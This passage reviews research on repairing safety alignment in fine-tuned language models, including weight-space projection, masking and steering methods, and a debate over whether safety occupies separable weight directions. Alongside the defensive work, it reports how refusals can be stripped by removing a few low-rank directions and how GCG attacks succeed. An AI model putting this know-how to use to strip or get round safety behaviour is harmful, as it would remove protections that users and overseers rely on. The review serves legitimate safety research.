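The bracket measures how strongly the output already points towards refusal, and the edit strengthens that signal in proportion. The edit should therefore do little on harmless prompts, where the signal is weak. It would also do nothing if fine-tuning had erased the signal, but that doesn't seem to happen. In a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the signal had lost only about a quarter of its strength. Almost none of that loss came from the weights of the edited block, so SPECTRA makes up for damage in earlier blocks without undoing it.

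Chhabra and colleagues tested public fine-tuned models, which is more realistic than training their own. GCG is an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. Each cell gives results before and after repair.

| Model | Domain | Domain accuracy (%) | Harmful domain requests that succeed (%) | GCG attacks that succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Medicine (PubMedQA) | 77.5 → 77.5 | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 |
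| | Law (hearsay questions) | 65.2 → 63.0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 |
| | Finance | 66.7 → 70.0 | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Medicine (PubMedQA) | 95.5 → 95.5 | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 |
| | Finance | 68.0 → 66.7 | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 |

The repair worked far better on Gemma than on Llama, whose finance model barely improved on harmful domain requests. The three Llama models already refused all 100 ordinary AdvBench prompts, so they had less to repair. Gemma's finance model gained the most safety but lost some general ability, with its score on BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, falling from 91% to 86%. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength of the repair and the number of directions for each model, which may make the repair look more effective than it is.

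Chhabra and colleagues also counted refusals of 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. SPECTRA raised the refusal rate by an average of 0.2 points, and SafeMERGE raised it by 15. SafeMERGE's result is very poor and hard to reconcile with how well it kept domain skill in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, so it may depend on Chhabra and colleagues' settings. If it holds up in other tests, it strongly supports narrower edits.

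### Shrinking the domain update softly

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' method, CSULoRA, adds nothing from another model. Like Safe LoRA, it compares the domain update with the alignment difference V. Safe LoRA's exact projection removes nothing when V has full rank, so CSULoRA keeps only the directions that hold 95% of V's squared size, and its projections then remove part of the update.

A weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, so V has main directions on both sides. CSULoRA builds an output projection P_L and an input projection P_R, and splits each update into four perpendicular blocks:

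- inside both sets of directions: P_L ΔW P_R
- inside the output directions only: P_L ΔW (I − P_R)
- inside the input directions only: (I − P_L) ΔW P_R
- outside both: (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R)

It keeps the block inside both at full size. To correct the others, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues look for a new update X that stays close to the old one but pays a penalty for its size in each of the other three blocks:

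minimise ½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖X_b‖²

where X_b is the part of X in block b and λ_b is that block's penalty. Since the blocks are perpendicular, their squared lengths simply add up, and each block can be solved separately. Setting the derivative for one block to zero gives

X_b − ΔW_b + λ_bX_b = 0, so X_b = ΔW_b/(1 + λ_b)

With no penalty, the block is unchanged, and a penalty of 1 halves it. A hard cut sets the block to zero, which is the limit as the penalty goes to infinity.

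The penalties come from the update itself. If E_b is the squared length of a block, then

λ_b = E_b/(E_inside + 0.05 E_total)

An update that fits V well might have a squared length of 70 in the inside block and 10 in each of the three outer blocks. Each penalty is then 10/75, so the outer blocks keep 88% of their length. The corrected update has a squared length of about 93, while a hard cut would leave 70.

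For an update that fits V badly, the soft rule removes almost as much as a hard cut. Suppose the update has a squared length of 100, with 5 inside both, 10 in each of the two mixed blocks and 75 outside both. The penalties are then 1 for each mixed block and 7.5 for the outside block, and the total falls to about 11, against 5 for a hard cut. The outside block falls from 75 to about 1, ending up smaller than the mixed blocks, which fall from 10 to 2.5 each. The optimisation yields the scaling factor 1/(1 + λ_b) for each block, but it doesn't justify the penalty values, which determine how much of the domain update survives.

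The corrected update can have a higher rank than the original, so a final step reduces it to the original LoRA rank, which changes the update slightly more.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested CSULoRA in the experiment described earlier, which mixed unsafe examples into the training data. These are the results for the aligned, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order:

| Model | IFEval (%) | General knowledge, ARC-Challenge (%) | AdvBench prompts not refused (%) |
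|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 → 83.0 → 79.2 | 72.0 → 73.4 → 73.3 | 2.7 → 60.6 → 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.5 → 84.4 → 85.8 | 77.1 → 76.1 → 77.3 | 2.5 → 48.9 → 1.4 |

CSULoRA gave the best safety result among the repairs Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested on either model, and it needed no per-model tuning. Deleting the whole update would also have restored the aligned model's refusals, but it would have erased the gain on IFEval. CSULoRA kept 60% of that gain on Llama and all of it on Gemma. The 40% lost on Llama is still substantial, though they describe it as a drop of 3.76 points.

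Ao and colleagues' Safe Pruning LoRA makes the hardest cut of all, since it deletes the whole update of each module it selects. People often group it with the finer repairs, but the smallest unit it edits is a module, the same as for Safe LoRA. Its novelty is in how it picks modules. It measures the distance between an update and its projection, dᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢ − PᵢΔWᵢ‖, and calculates

E-DIEM = (s_max − s_min)/IQR × (dᵢ − average d)

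where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest distances within the interquartile range, and IQR is the width of that range. Only dᵢ affects the ranking. Unlike the drift score, this distance doubles when the update doubles, so the method favours deleting large updates whatever their direction. This may be why it selected modules throughout Llama-2-7B, while the cosine score mostly selected modules near the beginning and end.

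Ao and colleagues also found that METEOR, a second measure of summary quality, rose slightly on Llama-2, from 40.9% to 41.5%. They report that pruning cut inference time by about 12%, but a LoRA update adds no inference time if it is merged into the model's weights.

Neither method did well in an outside test. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) ran both on instruction-tuned models fine-tuned in eight professional domains. The average attack success rate was 54.1% without repair, 46.8% with Safe Pruning LoRA and 43.6% with CSULoRA. Arazzi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, a network trained to turn unsafe LoRA updates into safe ones, but they gave both repairs the base and aligned weights they need. CSULoRA may have done better in its own test because that test used deliberately unsafe training examples, which may change the weights in a more distinct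 way than ordinary domain data does.

Arazzi and colleagues blame the use of the same fixed set of safe directions in every domain. They trained adapters with and without safety data and found that the resulting change in one domain was nearly perpendicular to the change in another (average cosine similarity 0.028). This is a good argument against using a single safety vector everywhere, but a weaker one against CSULoRA, because a subspace with hundreds or thousands of directions has room for many perpendicular changes. Two training runs on different data also differ in ways unrelated to safety, and in a space this large those differences would be nearly perpendicular anyway.

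### Choosing individual weights

An older method works at the finest scale possible. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, learn a mask with one number for every entry of the update. Their method, SOMF, can also merge several fine-tuned models at once, but for one model it reduces to

W_repaired = W_aligned + k(M ⊙ ΔW)

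where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and k is a merging coefficient. If an entry of the mask M is 0, that weight returns to its aligned value, and if it is 1, the domain change stays.

To learn the mask, Yi and colleagues use pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question. The weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the mask to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth random one. Each entry has a trainable number z, and at each step

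m = sigmoid((z + log(u/(1 − u)))/T)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and T is a temperature. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a low temperature pushes the result towards one end. Yi and colleagues tested this continuous mask and a binary version that rounds each entry to 0 or 1.

The SOMF paper calls the masked region a "safety subspace", but it is a set of coordinates, which is more restrictive than a set of directions. Suppose an update of (6, 4) consists of 5 units of skill along (1, 1) and 1 unit of damage along (1, −1). Removing the damaging direction would leave (5, 5). A binary mask can only produce (6, 4), (6, 0), (0, 4) or (0, 0), and a continuous mask can remove the damage only by reducing the update to (4, 4), which loses a fifth of the skill. SOMF's advantage is that it picks the entries that make the model's answers safer, without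 assuming that V or the model's activity on harmful prompts shows where safety is.

Yi and colleagues tested SOMF on WizardLM-7B-Uncensored with LoRA and on TinyLlama-1.1B with full fine-tuning. They gave both models safety training, then fine-tuned each on five tasks: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, code, and mathematics. The safety score is the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 rated better than the original model's, minus the percentage it rated worse, so it isn't a refusal rate. The table gives average safety scores and domain skill for the aligned models, the fine-tuned models, and the models repaired with the binary mask.

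| Measure | WizardLM-7B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on CatQA | 76.2 → 37.2 → 77.1 | 33.8 → 20.3 → 43.5 |
| Safety on BeaverTails | 52.8 → 8.4 → 33.7 | 46.8 → 29.4 → 46.1 |
| Code, HumanEval (%) | 1.2 → 12.8 → 11.7 | 7.9 → 11.0 → 10.8 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 8.7 → 10.3 → 10.5 | 1.3 → 15.1 → 15.2 |

The mask kept at least 90% of the gain from fine-tuning in all four skill results. For the larger model, safety recovered fully on CatQA but only a little over halfway on BeaverTails. Both models were very weak by current standards, and a model that scores 10% on GSM8K has little skill to lose in a repair.

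Yi and colleagues also compared SOMF with ordinary safety training after domain fine-tuning, which Djuhera and colleagues didn't test. On WizardLM, ordinary training cut the code score from 12.8% to 2.7% and the mathematics score from 10.3% to 4.6%, while the continuous mask left them at 12.3% and 10.5%. But ordinary training was safer in three of four comparisons, scoring 49.0 on BeaverTails against the mask's 33.1 after code training. The mask presumably protects skill because it only sets how much of each domain change is kept, while ordinary training can change the weights in any way. These results don't rule out a much lighter round of safety training, such as the ten to fifty examples that worked for Guo and colleagues.

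Later work corrected neurons, the individual units within a layer. According to *SLDR* (2026), a repair called NLSR identifies the neurons that matter most for safety and replaces their weights with ones from a safer reference model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that NLSR made models much safer than Safe LoRA did, with no significant loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

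### What each repair needs

All of these repairs need the aligned weights as well as the fine-tuned ones. Their other requirements differ:

| Repair | Smallest unit edited | Base weights | Harmful answers | Other safety data | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Module | Yes | No | No | No |
| SafeMERGE | Module | Yes | No | 100–2,500 safe answers | Once per aligned model |
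| Safe Pruning LoRA | Module | Yes | No | No | No |
| CSULoRA | Block of directions in a module | Yes | No | No | No |
| LSSF | One output direction of a module | No | 500 | 128 harmful questions with refusals | Once per aligned model |
| SPECTRA | One output direction, in one block of the model | No | No | Harmful and harmless prompts | No |
| SOMF | One entry of an update | No | Yes, in answer pairs | Safe answers, in the same pairs | For every fine-tuned model |

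CSULoRA is the only repair here that edits units smaller than a module without any safety data, but it needs the base weights. LSSF avoids needing the base weights by making a deliberately harmful copy of the model, which a company may not want on its servers. SOMF would be the most expensive for a company that hosts hundreds of customers' models, since the company would have to train a new mask for each model.

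The table leaves out the data needed to choose settings. LSSF has an entropy cut-off and direction weights. SPECTRA has a strength and a number of directions, which Chhabra and colleagues set differently for each model. Choosing these settings for a new model will probably take a set of harmful test prompts, as it does for Safe LoRA's threshold. CSULoRA fixes its two constants in advance, at 95% and 0.05, but Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested those values on only two small models.

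## Whether weight space contains a separate safety subspace

LSSF, SPECTRA and CSULoRA all assume that some directions in the weights matter more to safety than others. The term "safety subspace" covers three different claims about them:

- **Sufficiency:** changing the weights along a few directions is enough to restore refusals.
- **Necessity:** a safe model that loses those directions stops refusing.
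- **Specificity:** the directions carry safety and little else.

Weight directions can be necessary and sufficient for safety without being specific to it. Similarly, a kitchen light needs the house's main switch, and flipping the switch back after it trips restores the light, but the switch also controls the other rooms. A repair that relies only on sufficiency might still keep most of the domain skill, but only specificity gives a reason to expect this in advance. If the safe directions are also used for arithmetic, filtering an update along them will remove some arithmetic skill too.

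### The case against specificity

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested specificity on five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. (An earlier title called the subspaces simply "not distinct". Adding "linearly" was a fair correction, since the tests cover only straight directions.)

Like Safe LoRA, they start from the alignment difference V. They take the k output directions along which alignment training moved the weights furthest, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and use the projection P = UUᵀ. They then edit the domain update in one of two ways:

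- Keep only the top directions: W_aligned + PΔW
- Remove the top directions: W_aligned + (I − P)ΔW

Any projection weakens an update, so a fall in harmfulness proves little by itself. They therefore repeated each test with k directions drawn at random from all those in V, and again with k directions from a random matrix unrelated to V.

They fine-tuned all the weights of each aligned model, once on 20,000 mathematics examples and once on 4,000 harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset. If V's top directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should lie along them more than the mathematics update does. But both updates were spread evenly, so the share of an update's squared length that the projection kept grew in proportion to k, whichever directions they used.

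The top directions nevertheless had a larger effect on behaviour. The table shows the results when the projection kept a quarter of the directions. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness on AdvBench from 1 to 5.

| Model | GSM8K (%): aligned / full update | GSM8K (%): top / random from V / unrelated | Harmfulness: aligned / full update | Harmfulness: top / random from V / unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
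| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 / 36 | 21 / 16 / 17 | 2.80 / 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.11 / 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 / 30 | 24 / 23 / 23 | 1.74 / 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 / 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 / 61 | 53 / 50 / 50 | 1.55 / 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.66 / 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 / 72 | 64 / 63 / 63 | 1.47 / 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.55 / 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 81 | 74 / 75 / 75 | 1.30 / 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.44 / 1.40 |

The top directions preserved more harmful behaviour than random ones in all five models, and more mathematical skill in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions alters behaviour a lot, whether or not that behaviour relates to safety.

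The two effects aren't quite equal, though. On average, the top quarter of V's directions kept about 37% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 17% for a random quarter. For the gain in mathematics, it kept 29%, compared with 19%. With gains as small as 7 points, the difference between the two effects may be noise. If it is real, V's top directions are somewhat more related to safety than to mathematics. That would be a problem for Safe LoRA, because its fast matrix gives the largest multipliers to the part of the update inside those directions, which does the most harm per unit of length.

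Keeping 99% of the directions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 77%, erasing more than half the gain, although removing so few directions should barely affect an update. The likely cause is that some feed-forward matrices have more rows than columns. All of V's directions together then cover only part of the output space (4,096 of 11,008 dimensions in Llama-2-7B), and the projection discards whatever part of the update lies outside it. The random controls have the same problem, so the comparison between types of direction is still fair, but the table probably exaggerates how much a projection reduces skill.

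### Removing the top directions from a mixed update

In practice, a repair has to work on a single update that contains both skill and harm. Ponkshe and colleagues produced such an update by training on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed V's top directions from it. Mathematical skill and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top directions reduced skill more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as random removal. If the harm had its own directions among those at the top of V, harmfulness should have fallen much faster than skill.

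They plot these results as curves, while their tables for the mixed update report the opposite edit, which keeps only the chosen directions. On the two Llama models, keeping the top half preserved half of the gain in mathematics but less than a third of the rise in harmfulness. However, a random half of V's directions did slightly better than the top half on both measures on Llama-2-7B (26% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 2.09, against 25% and 2.15) and Qwen2.5-7B (76% and 1.46, against 75% and 1.60). Weakening the update can therefore preserve more of the mathematics gain than of the rise in harmfulness, but choosing V's top directions doesn't seem to improve that trade-off.

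After projection, the two smaller Qwen models still scored 61–62% and 64–65% on MMLU and refused only 3–6% of harmless prompts. These results therefore don't come from projections that broke the models or made them refuse everything.

Safety and skill might still be separable in a few layers, even if averaging over the whole network hides it. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by repeating both edits on one layer at a time, for ten layers spaced through the network. Neither edit separated safety from skill in any of them. The test concerns directions within a layer, so some layers could still contain more of the damage than others.

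### How much different updates overlap

Safety might also have its own directions somewhere other than at the top of V. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for them by comparing updates with each other. For each update, they take the fewest top directions that hold a chosen share of its squared length. If two updates need k₁ and k₂ directions, and those directions form the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

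The overlap is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Unrelated sets in d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which can be large. In three dimensions, a plane and a line at 45° to it have an overlap of 0.5, less than the 0.67 expected by chance.

Alignment training and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should share it. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model.

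The mathematics and harmful updates may overlap, whatever they teach, because they start from the same aligned weights and use the same short training recipe. The models' developers produced the alignment difference with far more data. A variant of the experiment partly controls for this. Ponkshe and colleagues trained two base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails and used the resulting change in place of the alignment difference. All three updates now came from the same recipe, and the safety update overlapped much more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. The general pattern also held for a Llama-3.2-1B model trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

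The overlap measure could still miss a small safety subspace. If two updates each have 1,000 top directions and share 20 that control refusals, those 20 add only 0.02 to the overlap.

The same limitation affects Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison of the models' internal activity, where the activity from two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the activity from mathematics questions. A single refusal direction, like the one SPECTRA uses, would hardly show up there. They accept that such directions can control refusals in a particular model, but dispute that the directions form a stable, safety-only subspace that survives further training.

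Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They ran published methods for locating "safety regions" on ten safety datasets each and measured overlap as the number of weights or neurons that all ten regions share, divided by the number that appear in at least one. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap was 0.29–0.42 and 0.57–0.72 for two methods that score individual weights. These ranges fell to 0.17–0.24 and 0.27–0.35 after Li and colleagues removed the weights that also matter for ordinary instructions. For the regions that NLSR, the neuron-level repair, relies on, the overlap was between 0.01 and 0.45 depending on the model, and below 0.1 after the same step.

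Requiring all ten regions to agree is a strict test. If each dataset picked out a true safety weight 95% of the time, only about 60% of those weights would appear in all ten regions. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost no weights, so 0.29 is far above chance. The scores suggest that the datasets agree on a core set of weights but differ on the rest. For the methods that score individual weights, regions also matched better when their datasets covered similar harms, so a repair that uses a narrow set of harmful prompts to find safety weights may miss other kinds of harm.

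### Evidence that a few directions are enough

The strongest support for sufficiency comes from *Safety at One Shot*, which repairs a model by training it for ten passes on a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass system security checks. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on GSM8K mixed with 100 harmful examples, 93.6% of harmful requests succeeded. The repair reduced this rate to zero, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84.7%. The same repair cut the success rate from 97.0% to 17.3% on Mistral-7B and from 96.4% to 10.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Both final rates were below those of the aligned models, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

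The choice of example matters. The paper selects its example from 256 candidates with an optimisation that weighs safety against task skill. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals of narrower requests often did worse, and the refusal of a malware request left a success rate of 16.4%.

To explain why so little training works, the paper computes the gradient of the loss on the safe example for each weight matrix and takes its singular value decomposition. It then replaces training with a direct edit along the first k pieces:

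W_repaired = W_finetuned − c(σ₁u₁q₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k q_kᵀ)

where c sets the strength. Setting k to 20 was enough to bring safety back to its level before harmful training. That is 20 directions per matrix, so if the edit covers all seven attention and feed-forward matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks, it uses 4,480 directions in total.

A short example on any subject has a low-rank gradient, because each token contributes at most one pair of directions to the gradient of each weight matrix. The low rank is therefore weaker evidence for a separate safety subspace than the similarity between refusal gradients. The gradient from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with the average gradient over the whole safe set, so different refusals push the weights in similar directions. Comparing them with the gradient of an ordinary instruction would show how much of that similarity is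 related to safety.

These results don't show that the edited directions affect only safety. Task skill could have survived because the edit was small, even if its directions also matter for other things. When the researchers trained on more safety examples, safety barely improved and task skill began to drop noticeably, as one would expect if moving further along these or nearby directions affects skill.

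### Evidence that some directions are necessary

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked which directions a safe model can't do without. They recorded each matrix's outputs while Llama-2-7B-Chat refused harmful requests, and again on ordinary instructions, and took the main output directions of each. Let P_s project onto the main directions for refusals and P_u onto those for ordinary instructions. The edit is

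W_edited = W − (I − P_u)P_sW

The method removes the matrix's effect along the refusal directions, except for the part that ordinary instructions also use. In one setting, removing six refusal directions while protecting 96 directions for ordinary instructions made the model fail to refuse 71% of harmful requests in normal use, and 97% when an attacker added an optimised string of characters. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed at 58%. In general, removing fewer than 100 of a matrix's 4,096 directions, about 2.5%, was enough to break safety while keeping accuracy above 50%.

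Without the protection for ordinary instructions, removing the single strongest refusal direction cut accuracy from 58% to 38%. The strongest directions on harmful prompts apparently include some that the model needs for any text. This was the concern about how LSSF chooses its directions.

These results support necessity and, to some extent, specificity, since the model lost its refusals while keeping its general ability. But Wei and colleagues tested only two Llama-2 chat models, and their tests of general ability, such as yes/no reading questions and science quizzes, don't show whether a newly learned domain skill would survive.

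Wei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken safety without changing the weights that matter most for it. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the rest on ordinary Alpaca examples. Even with two-thirds of the weights frozen, the model failed to refuse 85% of harmful requests after training on 50 examples, compared with 91% when nothing was frozen. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that harmful training consistently succeeded even when confined to a random low-rank subspace. A repair that inspects only a fixed set of safety directions may therefore miss much of the damage.

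### Evidence that safety can be separated

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that LoRA puts safety training into separate directions in weight space. They trained aligned models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, and LoRA damaged the models' general abilities far less than full fine-tuning did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while accuracy on competition mathematics barely changed, from 45.8% to 45.6%. Full fine-tuning on the same data made the model slightly safer but cut its mathematics score to 32.6% and its MMLU score from 54.5% to 9.3%.

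Their explanation is that the LoRA update is nearly perpendicular to the model's main directions. They compared the top eight input directions of each update with those of the original matrix. The largest cosine similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

But a figure below 0.1 is close to what unrelated directions would give. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, and the largest among the roughly 14,000 pairs in a model of this size would be about 0.06. So LoRA avoided the strongest directions of the original weights, but that doesn't mean safety has its own subspace. Mou and colleagues' comparison with LoRA updates for finance and code is better evidence. Those updates overlapped more with the original weights and damaged general ability more than the safety update did. However, they didn't measure the overlap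 between a safety update and a domain update, which is the overlap that matters when a repair adds one to the other.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, accept that safety is entangled with other concepts in a model's activations, but argue that they can be separated with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally represents a single concept. The researchers pick the features that differ most between safe and unsafe answers and start LoRA safety training from the corresponding directions.

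They also offer a proof that the autoencoder method finds the safety subspace more accurately than working with the activity directly. Suppose the true subspace has r dimensions. The direct method subtracts the average activity on unsafe answers from the average on safe ones, which gives a single direction. Even if that direction lies inside the true subspace, the squared distance between the two projection matrices is 1 + r − 2 = r − 1, so the error is √(r − 1) however much data one collects. The autoencoder method's error shrinks towards zero as its features become cleaner.

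The mathematics is right, but most of the result comes from comparing a method that can return only one direction with one that can return several. The proof also assumes that each concept has its own feature and that unrelated features don't differ at all between safe and unsafe answers. Together, these assumptions come close to assuming that safety is separable, which is the point in dispute.

The experiments are more persuasive. On the base model Gemma-2-9B, this starting point led to 99.6% safe answers, compared with 92.4% for ordinary LoRA, and an average score of 0.404 on general tests, compared with 0.350. On Gemma-2-2B, the safety gain was also large, but the general score hardly differed (0.366 against 0.362). Wang and colleagues were giving base models their initial safety training, so the results don't show that the same directions can repair a fine-tuned model without reducing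 its domain skill.

### Whether the findings conflict

Ponkshe and colleagues only kept or removed parts of a domain update and never added a safe update, so their results are compatible with 20 directions per matrix being enough to restore refusals. Their results don't contradict the claim of necessity either, because they left the aligned weights intact and edited only what later training had added.

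Studies disagree about whether any weight directions are specific to safety. Wei and colleagues removed refusals from Llama-2 with no loss of accuracy in one setting, while Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that no linear subspace captures safety in isolation. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how they chose the directions. Ponkshe and colleagues used V, which also reflects training in following instructions. Wei and colleagues started from the model's activity during refusals and excluded directions used for ordinary instructions. Without that exclusion, they found much the same entanglement as Ponkshe and colleagues did.

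The sceptical result is therefore strong evidence that V does not isolate safety, but weaker evidence that no set of directions does. A direct test would apply Wei and colleagues' edit to a domain update, adding mathematics problems to the ordinary instructions that the edit protects. If harmfulness then fell much faster than GSM8K accuracy, and faster than it does with random directions, the result would support a modest version of the claim that some directions are specific to safety.

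### Which repairs need a separate subspace

Projection methods would be the most affected if weight space has no separate safety subspace. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA both use V to decide which parts of an update to keep, and Ponkshe and colleagues name Safe LoRA among the methods that assume a stable safety subspace. If V's directions carry both skill and harm, projecting onto them mostly weakens the update, much as whole-model interpolation does. This casts more doubt on the explanation of why Safe LoRA works than on its results, which deleting the flagged updates might explain equally well.

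SafeMERGE depends less on specificity. It uses V only to choose modules, then relies on sufficiency by adding part of a safety-tuned model's update. This can work even if safety and skill share directions, provided refusals return before the domain skill degrades much. RESTA is similar because it adds a safety vector to the whole model. Entanglement still matters for both, because adding more safe weights than necessary will eventually disturb the domain skill. LSSF also adds safe weights but filters them first, so its filter needs at least some specificity to be useful.

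Methods that restrict the update during fine-tuning have more freedom than those that repair it afterwards. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) keeps updates out of directions that would affect the model's answers to harmful prompts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average harmfulness rate over three tasks was 2.4%, the same as before fine-tuning, and the model still learned the tasks. This doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because when training can't use some directions, it can often learn the same skill through others. A projection applied afterwards discards whatever skill lay in the directions it removes.

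*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety is entangled in the original weights and proposes rewriting them in a form that separates the safety-critical parts from those that learn the task. The method also acts during fine-tuning, so it can't repair a model that fine-tuning has already made unsafe.

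## Whether the drift score finds the layers that lost safety

SafeMERGE uses V only to choose modules, so it depends heavily on the drift score, which Safe LoRA also uses. Selective repair is worthwhile only if low scores mark the modules where fine-tuning damaged safety and the choice of modules affects the result. If correcting any 28 of Llama-2's 64 modules restored refusals equally well, the score would be useless even if it identified the damage perfectly.

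### What the score measures

Let cᵢ be the fast matrix C's multiplier for V's output direction i, and let pᵢ be the share of the update's squared length that lies along that direction. Working out the cosine between ΔW and CΔW gives

drift score = Σpᵢcᵢ / √(Σpᵢcᵢ²)

The score is the average multiplier divided by the root-mean-square multiplier. It equals 1 if C scales every part of the update equally, and falls as the multipliers become more unequal. If s is their standard deviation divided by their average, the score is 1/√(1 + s²). A threshold of 0.7 therefore flags a module when s exceeds about 1.02.

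Nothing in the formula can be negative, so the score can't be either. The direction of travel also drops out, because the shares pᵢ come from squared lengths. With V = diag(2, 0.5), some simple updates score as follows:

| Update | Drift score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), all in the strong direction | 1 |
| (1, 1), spread equally | 0.75 |
| (−1, −1), the exact reverse | 0.75 |
| (1, 4), mostly in the weak direction | 0.47 |
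| (0, 1), all in the weak direction | 1 |

The update (1, 4) has the lowest score possible for this V. Moving the rest of the update into the weak direction raises the score from the minimum to the maximum. A real update covers thousands of directions and won't reach these extremes. But for the score to be low, most of the update must still lie where V is small, and the part where V is large must be big enough to dominate the result.

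Djuhera and colleagues interpret the score differently, writing that SafeMERGE merges a module only when its update is "sufficiently orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction". But the score can't detect opposition. An update of −V completely undoes alignment training and returns the module to its base-model weights. In the example above, this update scores 0.97, the same as an update of +V, and no threshold that Djuhera and colleagues or Hsu and colleagues recommend would flag it. The claim about orthogonality is only partly right. If an update is perpendicular to all of V's output directions, CΔW is zero and the score is undefined, while a nearly perpendicular update can score high or low.

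The missing sign matters more because domain training doesn't always weaken safety. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, training on GSM8K cut Qwen-3-4B's harmfulness rate from 27.0% to 8.5%. The drift score would be the same for those updates as for their opposites. The cosine between ΔW and V itself is easy to compute and has a sign, which is negative when the two point in opposite directions. It would still mix safety with instruction-following, as V does.

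The score also doesn't depend on which inputs trigger an update. C acts only on the output side, so replacing an update's input directions with others of the same strength leaves the score unchanged. An update that changes how a module responds to harmful requests would get the same score as one that makes the same change in response to arithmetic.

### What an unrelated update would score

A threshold of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what an update with no relation to safety would score. Suppose V's entries were independent random numbers, and the update were spread evenly over V's output directions. The score would then be about

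1/√(1 + rows/columns)

For Llama-2-7B's square matrices, that is 0.71. Djuhera and colleagues' best thresholds, from 0.65 to 0.75, lie on either side of it.

The baseline also depends on the module's shape. A value matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, so its baseline is 0.89, while the baseline for the square query matrices is again 0.71. If V were random, a threshold of 0.75 would flag every query module and no value module, whatever the model had been fine-tuned on. Real alignment differences are probably more concentrated in a few directions than a random matrix is, which would lower the baseline by a different amount in each module.

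Some of the flagged modules may therefore score low because of the difference between the base and aligned models rather than because of fine-tuning. Scoring random updates in every module would test this and takes little compute. If the score flags mostly the same modules for random updates as for the real ones, it is weak evidence of damage.

The evidence is suggestive but mixed. Hsu and colleagues' plot for the dialogue model shows only a few modules with notably low scores, and the number of modules they corrected rose with the share of harmful data, though they may have chosen that number by hand. But their threshold of 0.35 flagged too few modules in Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' two newer models, which had lost about half their refusals. The same score evidently doesn't indicate the same amount of damage in every model.

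### SafeMERGE's evidence for the score

Djuhera and colleagues test the score by replacing it with Euclidean distance, which depends on both the size and the direction of the weight change. They argue that a large change is not necessarily unsafe, so distance flags useful domain updates. The table gives the results after mathematics training.

| Model | Measure | Aligned (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Merged by distance (%) | Merged by cosine (%) |
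|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K accuracy | 73.8 | 78.2 | 42.1 | 78.5 |
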